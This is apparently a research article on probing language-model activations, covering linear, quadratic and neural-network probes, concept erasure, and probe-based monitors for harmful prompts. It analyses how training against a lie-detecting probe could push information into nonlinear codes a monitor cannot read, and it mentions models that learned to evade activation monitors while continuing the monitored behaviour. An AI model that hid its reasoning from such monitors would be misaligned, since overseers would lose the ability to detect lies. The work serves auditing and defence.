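With the controls in place, Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.21 and 0.28. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but the 3B version scored 0.091 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093. In the Pythia family, whose models share a dataset and most of their training procedure, six models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, and none of their layers scored much higher.

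The evidence that architecture is the cause is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Those three Pythia models come in only two sizes, and one repeats another's training on a cleaned version of the dataset. They are also the only models in the family with either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effect of layers can't be separated from the effect of heads. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 0.313, so training must matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

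### Is the information missing or in another form?

A low score from a linear probe could mean that the information is weak or absent, or that it has a form the probe can't read. To find out which, Carmichael trained neural-network probes, choosing their settings on separate data. The table compares their scores with those of linear probes on the same test set.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Gain |
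|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.174 | 0.198 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, first layer | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, late layer | 0.104 | 0.147 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.043 |

If the low-scoring models stored the same information in a nonlinear form, the neural network should have gained much more on them than on the others. It gained 0.014 to 0.043 on the low-scoring models and 0.024 to 0.067 on the seven higher-scoring ones. This is fairly good evidence that most of the missing signal isn't stored in a nonlinear form that a small neural network can read.

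The signal in Pythia 1.4B is better described as "weak" than "collapsed". The linear probe beat all ten probes trained on shuffled labels. The neural network scored 0.172, which is above the 0.15 that Carmichael uses as a detection floor and almost equal to the linear probe's score on Gemma 3 1B, which the paper counts among the models that keep the signal.

When Carmichael used a neural network instead of a linear formula to control for confidence and norm, the linear probe's score on Llama 3.2 3B fell to −0.005, so the little it had found was apparently confidence or norm. A simpler explanation for the low score is that the model's stated confidence may already reflect everything its activations reveal about its likely errors. A probe that controls for confidence would then have nothing left to find, and its low score would not indicate a defect in the model or a hidden code.

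Several nonlinear forms remain untested. The neural networks had only 64 or 128 hidden units and were tested on only one layer in each Pythia model and two in Llama. More importantly, the tests excluded a length code from the start, because both the labels and the score control for the norm. In GPT-2, adding the norm to the controls left the score at 0.289, so length seems to have contributed little there, but this doesn't show whether the low-scoring models carry a length code.

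Too little data can also produce a convincing null result. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the linear probe scored near the detection floor with fewer than 450 training tokens per dimension, or about 400,000 in total. Above 600 per dimension, it reached its normal score. The low scores varied little between random seeds, so repeating the experiment would have made the false null result look reliable. Carmichael reports that the Llama and Pythia models with low scores still scored low with ample data.

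The signal in Pythia 1.4B was strong early in training. After 256 steps, the model scored 0.297, close to the 0.315 of Pythia 1B, which has the same number of dimensions. Around step 16,000, both scores were below 0.15. The 1B model then recovered to 0.246, while the 1.4B model ended at 0.106, even though it became better at predicting text than the 1B model. Ordinary training, with no penalty on probes, can therefore weaken a linear signal. These scores measure only the linear signal, so they don't show whether some of the information changed form.

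## Whether training can push information out of a linear probe's sight

A penalty on linear probes could have a stronger effect than ordinary training. As the first section explained, it may lead a network to move a property into a form the probes can't read instead of deleting it. That argument has four premises:

1. The network needs a property for its task, so deleting it would raise the task loss.
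2. Something in training penalises the property's linear readability.
3. A nonlinear code for the property is available at low cost.
4. Training finds that code.

Whether the first two premises hold depends on what the developer does. The second would hold if the developer added a lie-detecting probe to the training loss or, less directly, retrained a model until the probe stopped firing. The other two premises are claims about how networks learn, and there is experimental evidence on both.

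### Networks learn from means first

Neural networks tend to learn differences between class means first, then differences in covariance, and only later differences in higher moments, a pattern called the distributional simplicity bias. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) demonstrated it in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained identical copies on imitations of the photographs. The simplest imitations were drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, so they preserved only the class means and covariances. For about 50 training steps, the copy trained on these was as accurate on real photographs as the network trained on the real ones. Copies trained on two more realistic sets of imitations, which also captured higher-order statistics, matched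 that network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They shifted the mean and covariance of one class's images to match those of another class. After 1,024 steps, one architecture assigned over 40% of the altered images to the class whose statistics they had borrowed, where chance is 10%. By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to these statistics. The Pythia language models learned in the same order, matching the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. (Token frequencies are moments too. If 1 marks the token that occurs and 0 marks all others, the frequency of a token is the average of one coordinate, and the frequency of a pair is the average of a product of two.)

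Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, calculated how quickly a very simple denoiser, a network that learns to remove noise from its input, picks up structure in its data. The data have d dimensions and look like pure noise except along one hidden direction. The overlap α between the network's weights and that direction is about 1/√d when the weights are random and 1 when they are perfectly aligned. If the lowest-order statistic that reveals the direction has order k, each early training step changes α by an amount proportional to α^(k−1).

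With 10,000 dimensions, α starts at about 0.01. A difference in variance (k = 2) then moves it in proportion to 0.01, while a fourth-order difference moves it in proportion to 0.01³, or one millionth. Bardone and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to d in the first case and at least as fast as d³ in the second. The number needed in the fourth-order case falls to roughly d if the data also contain a pairwise signal that is correlated with the fourth-order one. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) found the same progression from low to high orders in two-layer networks, using data whose skewness and other higher-order statistics they could control.

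It is less clear why real networks follow this order. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI should study training itself, suggests that networks may simply favour frequent patterns, which in natural data happen to be ones that low-order statistics describe well.

All this evidence also concerns the statistics of a network's inputs. In a hidden layer, the statistics depend on the earlier weights, which training can adjust together with the later weights that use those statistics. Even so, as with inputs, the later weights can probably learn from a difference in means right away, from a difference in covariance more slowly, and from the parity of many features hardly at all. So if a penalty rules out differences in means, we should expect information to move into the covariances first, and much less often into higher-order statistics.

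### Erasing the easy clues from images

To test how well networks learn without easy clues, Quirke and Belrose erased class information from three image datasets and trained several kinds of network on the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is large when a network needs many examples to reach a low loss.

They compared four erasers. LEACE equalises the class means. QLEACE, which they derived, also equalises the class covariances, while changing the data as little as possible on average. A third method adjusts the images step by step until the class means and covariances nearly match. The fourth applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. The table shows how hard CIFAR-10 was to learn after they had standardised every pixel.

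| Network | Unedited | LEACE | LEACE, then directions deleted | Stepwise adjustment | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, a transformer for images | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

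Removing the differences in means slowed learning in every architecture, and making the networks wider didn't help. In the table, LEACE raised the difficulty by 10% to 19% for three of the networks, but by only 2% for ConvNeXt, which is within the variation between random seeds. The networks could still learn the classes without any linear clue, though it was moderately more difficult. This supports the third premise, although the alternative clues were already in the images, so the networks did not have to create them.

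The quadratic method QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks. In ConvNeXt and Swin, it slowed early learning more than any other method, but after about 16 passes through the training images the loss suddenly fell and ended up lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Swin's score in the table is still high because the area includes the slow start. Backfiring also occurred in shallow feedforward networks on one of the other datasets. Quirke and Belrose attribute it to all of the quadratic methods in their conclusion, but report it only for QLEACE in their results.

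QLEACE can backfire because it applies a different formula to each class. Suppose two classes are the same size and each image is a single number x. In class A, x is −1 or +1 with equal odds. In class B, x is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −1 or +1 with equal odds. The standard deviations are 1 for class A and 0.5 for class B. Because both classes contain −1 and +1, the best possible classifier is 87.5% accurate.

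QLEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.75 by multiplying class A by 0.75 and class B by 1.5. Class A now has the values ±0.75, and class B has the values 0 and ±1.5. The means and variances match, so no quadratic probe can beat the best constant guess on a convex loss. But the classes no longer share any values, so a more flexible classifier can separate them perfectly. Something similar happens with images, which fill a box because pixel values lie within a fixed range. QLEACE stretches and slants this box differently for each class, so a network can identify the class by learning to recognise the box's shape.

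Backfiring is an artefact of the eraser. QLEACE had access to the class labels and added new clues about them to the images, so the result isn't evidence that networks hide information. It does show that checking only low-order statistics can mislead, because the check would have passed even though the class had become easier to read. A test after ten passes would also have suggested that the erasure worked.

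The example also suggests how a network could build such a code by itself. Once its early layers have computed a property, the network can transform the activations differently in each class, as QLEACE does using labels. In principle, this could hide the property from both linear and quadratic probes, but high-order statistics are hard to learn, so training is unlikely to find such a code often.

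### Training against an adversary

Fairness research has the longest record of penalising networks when an attribute can be read from their activations. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict an attribute such as race from the main network's activations. The main network is trained to do its task and to make the adversary fail.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) applied this method to tweets. The main network predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attribute to be removed was the author's race (estimated from dialect and location), gender or age. In their main tests, each attribute was balanced within each task label, so it did not help predict the label.

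During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its activations. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | No adversary in training | Adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
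| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed only some of the information, although the adversary's own score made the removal look complete. The adversary and the new classifier were both small neural networks with one hidden layer of the same size, so the difference in their scores isn't a gap between linear and nonlinear probes. The adversary likely scored lower because it trained on activations that were still changing, and the main network only had to defeat its current weights. The new classifier trained on fixed activations. A larger adversary, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. An auditor should therefore train a new probe and never rely on the score of one that took part in training.

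These results also complicate the first premise. The attributes were useless for the tasks, yet they remained readable after both ordinary and adversarial training, perhaps because dialect is closely tied to the words that the network needs. A property that isn't useful can remain readable if it is hard to separate from something useful.

Researchers proposed linear erasure as a more tractable alternative to adversarial training (*LEACE*), but it protects only against linear predictors. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used a linear eraser to remove gender from two kinds of text representation, and a kernel classifier still identified gender with over 99% accuracy. The paper then introduced an eraser that works in a kernel's feature space. This eraser protected against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover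 gender.

Exact protection against a probe with a Gaussian kernel would also protect against every other probe, because it would make the two classes' distributions identical. In practice, erasure requires approximating the kernel from samples and then training a neural network to reproduce the edit in the original space. An adversary's failure therefore shows only that the edit defeated that adversary.

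Ravfogel and colleagues take the 99% as concrete evidence that the representations encode gender nonlinearly. A nonlinear trace does exist, but as the example of violent and fraudulent requests showed, an ordinary linear code can leave one once someone erases its linear part. The kernel method also edits finished representations, so it doesn't test whether a network under pressure would learn to write and read a nonlinear code.

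In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a method that protects against nonlinear adversaries. The method changes the representation gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. A network trained against a broad family of probes would presumably face a similar trade-off between hiding a property and preserving the other information in its activations.

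### Small classifiers trained against a linear probe

To test the whole argument, we need a network that is penalised for making a property linearly readable but must still use that property for its task. The last task in the BlueDot puzzle produced several such networks, because some entrants penalised linear readability while their classifiers still had to predict all eight features.

One entrant reserved two dimensions for country and let training determine how they encoded it. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.519 and a neural-network probe 0.974, while the classifier was 94.9% accurate on country. The texts that mention a country had split into two clumps, with the other texts in a band between them. Texts with and without a country thus differ in variance along one axis, as we would expect if information pushed out of the means goes first to the covariances. This is only one small model,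 but the entrant did not specify that arrangement.

Other attempts prescribed a shape. The table shows the AUC for country in each model.

| Intended code for country | Linear probe | Nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|
| No shape prescribed | 0.519 | 0.974 |
| Two discs (training produced a single cloud) | 0.65 | 0.974 |
| Inner and outer layers of a sphere | 0.574 | 0.9997 |
| Inner and outer layers of a helical tube | 0.671 | 0.994 |

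A nonlinear method could still read country from all four models, but only the first model reduced the linear probe's performance nearly to chance. The sphere and helix models came from another entrant, whose linear probe covered all 64 neurons in the layer. Both also performed somewhat worse on the task, with average AUC over all eight features falling from more than 0.99 to 0.980 and 0.974.

A third entrant's results suggest why a property is harder to hide in a whole layer. This entrant stored sentiment as the radius of a ring. A linear probe could not read sentiment from two dimensions reserved for the ring. When the ring shared a 64-neuron layer with the other features, the radius still predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the full layer scored 0.93. Traces of sentiment remained spread across the other dimensions, and training harder against the probe ruined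 the layer. Probing only part of a layer can therefore make a property seem much better hidden than it is.

A fourth entrant designed a more elaborate code, in which three other features determined where the layer stored country. The classifier was 98.9% accurate. A linear probe for country was 63.6% accurate, but a quadratic probe was about 99% accurate.

These classifiers show that all four premises can be true at once in a small network. Researchers have also trained language models against monitors that read their activations. In some experiments, the models learned to evade the monitor while continuing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

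### Codes that appear without a penalty

Some networks, such as the one-layer truth model and the small GRUs, develop nonlinear codes even when nothing penalises linear ones. Their tasks and architectures explain those codes, and none of these networks received any information about a probe.

BlueDot's announcement doesn't explain how the organisers trained the original puzzle classifier, so it isn't a clean example of training hiding information from a linear probe. The entrant who built the sphere and helix models trained classifiers with almost the same architecture for the same eight features. Before the entrant added any penalty on linear access, these classifiers had a linear AUC for country above 0.999. Ordinary training alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the original's distance code.

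In the same experiments, adding a nonlinear code without penalizing the linear one left country linearly readable. Training arranged country almost perfectly into the inner and outer layers of the sphere, but a linear probe on the full network layer still had an AUC of 0.9998. Moving an activation from one layer of the sphere to the other changed the classifier's score for country by only 0.02, so the classifier was getting country from outside the sphere. The entrant then added a penalty on linear access and trained later network layers to respond to the sphere. The linear AUC fell to 0.574, and the same edit changed the score by 3.1. Because the entrant made both changes together, we can't attribute the switch to the penalty alone.

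None of these studies found a network that moved a property out of a linear probe's reach to avoid detection. Networks hid properties from probes only when the training loss rewarded it, and the nonlinear codes that appeared without that reward had ordinary explanations. This is weak evidence against deliberate hiding in large models, because the networks studied were too small and too narrowly trained to have a goal that hiding could serve. A real test would compare a model's activations when it expects to be monitored with its activations when it does not.

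### Are linear codes cheaper to read?

As Elhage and colleagues noted, a single neuron can read a direction. Reading |h| takes two neurons, and the puzzle classifier relied mainly on 16 to read distance in a plane. If many later layers use the property, each needs its own decoder. Later layers also learn to use a difference in means sooner than they learn to use a nonlinear code.

Later layers are nonlinear, so they already contain the neurons needed to decode information that a linear probe misses. A gated layer can compute an exact product with only two. In a layer with thousands of neurons, saving a dozen is a weak incentive to keep the information linearly readable, and even a modest penalty on linear readability could outweigh it. Sometimes decoding needs no neurons at all, as in the truth model, where normalisation decodes the information.

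Linear codes may therefore be common in ordinary training because nonlinear ones are harder for later layers to read, but this gives an auditor little protection once training penalises linear codes. The auditor has somewhat more protection when several later layers need the same property, because the most efficient solution is often to decode it once and write the result as a direction, which a linear probe can find. In the original puzzle classifier, country became linearly readable again one layer after it had stopped being so. A penalty on one layer may thus leave the property linearly readable in the next.

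A penalty on every layer would remove that protection, except where the output requires information to be linearly readable. A language model computes its next-token scores linearly from its last activation, so anything directly reflected in those scores must be linearly readable from that activation. A model that lies must therefore make its false answer linearly readable, but it doesn't have to do so for the fact that the answer is a lie.

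## Quadratic, kernel and neural-network probes, and how they overfit

A model could represent that its answer is a lie in a way that a linear probe cannot read, so an auditor may want a probe that can detect more than a difference in means. But a nonlinear probe can fit many more functions, so it needs more labelled examples. With too few, training picks a function that fits accidents of the training set and does poorly on new data, and the auditor gets a null result even if the information is there.

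### Building a nonlinear probe

Every probe below computes a score from an activation x with d coordinates. A full quadratic probe computes

score(x) = xᵀWx + w·x + b,

where W is a symmetric d × d matrix. The first term is a weighted sum of all squares and pairwise products, of which there are d(d + 1)/2. The linear weights and the constant add d + 1 more coefficients. For 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in Llama 3 8B, the total is 8,394,753.

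A low-rank quadratic probe replaces the large matrix with R products of two weighted sums:

score(x) = Σᵣ (uᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x) + w·x + b.

R is the probe's rank. XOR needs only one product, with u picking out one feature and v the other. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) instead uses weighted squares λᵣ(uᵣ·x)², which take about half as many weights per term. Two squares can always replace one product, since 4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)².

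The Gaussian discriminant is also quadratic, but its coefficients come from a formula. Suppose each class is normally distributed, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, derive the best possible score, the log odds of the positive class:

- W = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)
- w = Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋
- b = −½(μ₊ᵀΣ₊⁻¹μ₊ − μ₋ᵀΣ₋⁻¹μ₋ + ln(|Σ₊|/|Σ₋|)) + ln(P₊/P₋)

P₊ and P₋ are the fractions of inputs in each class. For the earlier example of N(0, 9) against N(0, 1), the score is (4/9)x² − ln 3, which changes sign at |x| ≈ 1.57, the same threshold as before. If the covariances are equal, W is zero and the probe is linear.

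The formula needs the inverse of each covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if a class has fewer examples than dimensions. With slightly more examples the inverse exists but is unreliable. If every true variance is 1, a covariance matrix estimated from 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions still has variances between about 0.009 and 3.6 along its own axes, and inverting it turns the smallest into a weight of more than 100. Zhu and Khalili therefore use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards something simpler:

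(1 − λ)(class covariance + pooled covariance) + λ × (average variance in the class) × identity matrix.

They describe the most heavily shrunken version, λ = 1, as a difference-in-means probe, but this is exact only if both classes have the same average variance. Otherwise W is a nonzero multiple of the identity and the probe also uses the squared norm, so it can read information encoded in a vector's length.

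A kernel classifier compares a new activation with each training example xᵢ:

score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

A kernel probe with the kernel (1 + x·x′)² is a full quadratic probe, without computing the products of input coordinates explicitly. With a Gaussian kernel, it can approximate any continuous function, given enough examples.

A small neural network computes

score(x) = c·ReLU(Ax + a) + b,

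where each row of A holds the weights of one hidden neuron. Training a neural network or a low-rank probe is not a convex problem, so different random starting weights can lead to different probes.

| Probe | Coefficients to fit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Quadratic with 1 product | 12,289 |
| Quadratic with 16 products | 135,169 |
| Neural network with 64 hidden neurons | 262,273 |
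| Quadratic with 64 squares | 266,305 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |
| Gaussian kernel with 10,000 training examples | 10,001, plus the stored examples |

### Fitting any labels at all

Training a full quadratic probe to give n chosen scores to n activations means solving n linear equations in 8,394,753 unknowns. If the activations are in general position, meaning that none of these equations is redundant, a solution exists for any n up to 8,394,753, so the probe can fit even random labels perfectly.

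A linear probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples. With 10,000 randomly labeled examples, it almost certainly can't classify them all correctly, whereas a full quadratic probe has about 839 coefficients per example. A Gaussian kernel probe can fit any labels on any number of distinct activations, because each new example adds a coefficient.

This count measures how much a probe can memorise, but training may still find a solution that generalises better. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained nonlinear probes with two layers of 100 neurons on about 3,200 prompts and saw at most mild overfitting on validation data. When a property is easy to read, a probe tends to learn the real signal before it memorises the rest, but a faint second-order feature gives it a much weaker signal to learn from.

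### The cost of not knowing where to look

Suppose an auditor has 5,000 examples per class and suspects that a property changes the variance along one known axis. For normally distributed data, the ratio of the two estimated variances has a standard error of about √(4/5,000), or 2.8%. The auditor can therefore detect a difference of about 9%, which is three standard errors.

An auditor who knows only that the axis is one of the 4,096 coordinates must test all of them, and about 11 will show a difference that large by chance. Requiring a difference of five standard errors removes nearly all of these false alarms but raises the smallest detectable difference to about 15%.

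An axis that could point in any direction is far harder to find. Suppose the auditor whitens the data so that one class has variance 1 in every direction, then takes the top eigenvector of the other class's estimated covariance matrix, which is the direction in which that class appears to vary most. Chance alone produces estimated variances of up to 3.6, so this search would not pick out a direction with a true variance of 1.09.

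The Baik, Ben Arous and Péché threshold, a standard result in random matrix theory, makes this precise. When n and d are both large, the top eigenvector carries information about the true axis only if the variance along that axis is above 1 + √(d/n), which is about 1.9 here. The cosine similarity between the eigenvector and the true axis is only about 0.3 at a variance of 2, and about 0.75 at a variance of 3. Lowering the threshold to 1.09 would take about 500,000 examples per class. In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the whitening, which raises the threshold.

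An auditor who already has an idea of what to look for therefore needs much less data. A linear probe for a related property can provide a candidate axis, as the food direction did in the BlueDot puzzle. Detecting a difference in overall length requires no search, because adding the squared norm to a linear probe adds only one coefficient.

Another way to shrink the search is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. A full quadratic on 64 such directions has 2,145 coefficients. Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *On unsupervised projections and second order signals*, found that PCA can preserve differences in covariance even when the class means are equal. At moderate sample sizes, PCA remained effective, while a projection designed to separate the classes optimally was less effective because of errors in the estimated covariances.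 They also showed that PCA offers no useful guarantee without assumptions about the class covariances, since the direction that distinguishes the classes may have little variance.

Lee and Kondor trained probes on Pythia 410M to predict whether a word was singular or plural. A linear probe on all 1,024 dimensions had a balanced accuracy of 92.9%, while a quadratic probe on 64 PCA directions had 85.5%. The quadratic probe probably did worse because PCA had discarded part of the linear signal.

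### Higher-order signals

*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone et al., 2023) measured how much data different methods need to find one hidden direction that distinguishes two classes. One class was normal noise in d dimensions. In an easier task, the other class had a larger variance along the hidden direction. In a harder task, the two classes had equal covariances, and the lowest-order moments that differed were the fourth.

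| Method | Difference in variance | Fourth-order difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer neural network | about d examples | about d² examples |
| Random features, an approximation to a kernel | about d² examples | no better than guessing with d² |

For 4,096 dimensions, d² is about 17 million. These are growth rates, so the number needed in a particular case could be several times larger or smaller. (The d³ that Bardone and colleagues proved for fourth-order statistics applies to one simple denoiser.)

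More computation could in principle make up for some of the missing data. Székely and colleagues' analysis suggests that searching every possible direction could succeed at the harder task with about d examples, but the running time grows exponentially with d. If a widely used conjecture about efficient algorithms is correct, no method in a broad class can succeed in a reasonable time with many fewer than d² examples.

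An auditor with tens of thousands of labels therefore can't expect a neural-network probe to find a purely fourth-order code along an unknown direction in a wide layer. Given unlimited data, such a probe could detect codes that a quadratic probe can't, but it may add little with the data available. The puzzle classifier was much easier to probe because its layer had only 64 neurons.

### When quadratic terms help

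Lee and Kondor tested quadratic probes on subject-verb agreement, a property that requires a product. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is XOR with the classes swapped. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair of words. They then trained a second probe on those scores to predict agreement. The table shows the second probe's AUC.

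| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe can represent every function that the rank-1 probe can, but it scored 7 to 13 points lower than the rank-1 probe across this task and a harder one that combined agreement with verb tense. The full quadratic had 1,891 coefficients, compared with 184 for the rank-1 probe, and it overfit even in only 60 dimensions, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on the training data.

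These results don't show that Pythia stores agreement in a nonlinear code. Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so the models never processed the two together. The product comes from how the label is defined, and the models only had to represent each word's grammatical number, which is linearly readable.

The quadratic terms also worked best on scores that already isolated the relevant features. In a related test on Pythia 410M, a quadratic probe with nine features built from singular/plural scores had a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 73.0% for a probe with 3,072 features built from the raw activations. However, the raw-activation probe multiplied only matching coordinates of the two activations, so it was not a full quadratic and depended on the choice of axes. A low-rank probe on the raw activations might have done better.

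The same approach applies to safety monitoring. Lee and Kondor define a mismatch as a case in which a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is the XOR of the prompt's risk and the model's refusal. Given one score for risk and one for refusal, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.906, a rank-1 quadratic 0.976 and a full quadratic 0.974. With only two inputs, a full quadratic has six coefficients and little room to overfit.

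For many single properties, quadratic terms add nothing. In Pythia 70M, a full quadratic probe for singular and plural was 91.7% accurate and took 44 minutes to train, while a linear probe was 91.9% accurate and took 38 seconds. Zhu and Khalili also found that quadratic probes had no consistent advantage in detecting harmful prompts. Their linear probe was 92.9% accurate, and their quadratic probes of rank 1, 2 and 4 were between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate. The linear probe had the highest AUC, at 0.997, which left almost no room for improvement on this test.

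Zhu and Khalili were mainly interested in steering, where quadratic probes did help. The direction that most increases a quadratic score is 2Wx + w, which changes with the activation x. On Llama 2 7B, steering along this direction raised the share of truthful answers to 41.6%, compared with 38.1% for a linear probe's fixed direction. Steering every input along the average of the quadratic directions gave only 38.6%. A quadratic probe can therefore be more useful than a linear probe for changing a model's behaviour, even if it is no better at reading the property.

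Oldfield and colleagues obtained larger gains from more data. Their truncated polynomial classifiers start with a linear probe and add terms of higher degree one at a time:

score(x) = w·x + b + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ, for k = 2, …, N.

They freeze the earlier terms when they train each new one, so a monitor can stop after any degree and use the later terms only for uncertain cases. They trained degree-5 classifiers with 64 terms per degree to detect harmful prompts in four language models, using two datasets with about 87,000 and 301,000 training prompts.

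The polynomials matched or beat neural networks of the same size. In Gemma 3 27B, they were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on some categories of harm. Part of that gap may be luck, because it is the largest of several and the test set had only about 1,700 prompts across all categories. Rank-1 terms did not reliably beat the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend a rank of at least about 32. They did not test small datasets, where they expect both polynomials and neural networks to need stronger regularization.

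So the best rank depends on the property. Agreement is a single product by construction, but harm covers many topics, and each may need its own terms.

### Combining the tokens of a prompt

Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt has one activation per token, so a monitor must also combine the tokens into one decision. The simplest method averages a linear score over all tokens. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ for token j, then takes a weighted average:

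score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

The vector q determines which tokens count most in the average, and v scores them. The full probe adds up several of these averages, each with its own q and v. The table compares probes trained without long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
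| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

A short request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens hardly changes the average, so the ordinary linear probe missed nearly every long-context attack. The moving-average probe, which has the same kind of linear weights trained in the same way, missed only 1.7%. The information was linearly readable at individual tokens, but averaging had diluted it. Because the moving-average probe takes the highest score, it also raised many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed attention probe gave a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

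The nonlinear attention probe's failure on long prompts also shows that a more flexible probe doesn't necessarily generalize better to new conditions. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

A nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one because the linear probe was poorly trained. On a collection of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of about 0.81, and their attention probe about 0.98. Logistic regression from an earlier study reached about 0.95 on the same datasets. They attribute their linear probe's lower score to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Most of the attention probe's apparent advantage therefore came from poor training of the linear probe.

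Averaging activations over tokens can hide second-order features in particular. Suppose a coordinate is randomly −1 or +1 at each token when a property is present, and 0 when it is absent. Its average over a long prompt is close to 0 in both cases, but the average of its square is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations before applying their polynomials, so they can miss such a feature even though the polynomials contain squares.

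### Checks and what they catch

Testing a probe on ordinary held-out data shows whether it has memorised individual examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut that both the training and the test data contain. Lee and Kondor demonstrated this with a classifier that used only the words of a prompt and no activations. It detected jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.98 and toxic text with an AUC of 0.90. When they matched the vocabulary of toxic and harmless examples, its AUC for toxicity fell to 0.71. The AUC of a linear probe that they had transferred from one Qwen model to another fell less, from 0.95 to 0.85. Test data from a new source also exposes reliance on a shortcut, provided the new source doesn't share it.

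Control tasks with random labels can detect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In their experiment with random tags, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Bilinear probes, which multiply weighted sums, were also more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy, so probes with quadratic terms need not memorise as much as neural networks do.

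The control has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Such a probe could score well by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

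Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language. The best solution to the control task is to memorise each word's tag, so it may be a poor comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a language model with random weights instead of a trained one. A high control score therefore depends on how easily the activations reveal which word occurred, as well as on the probe.

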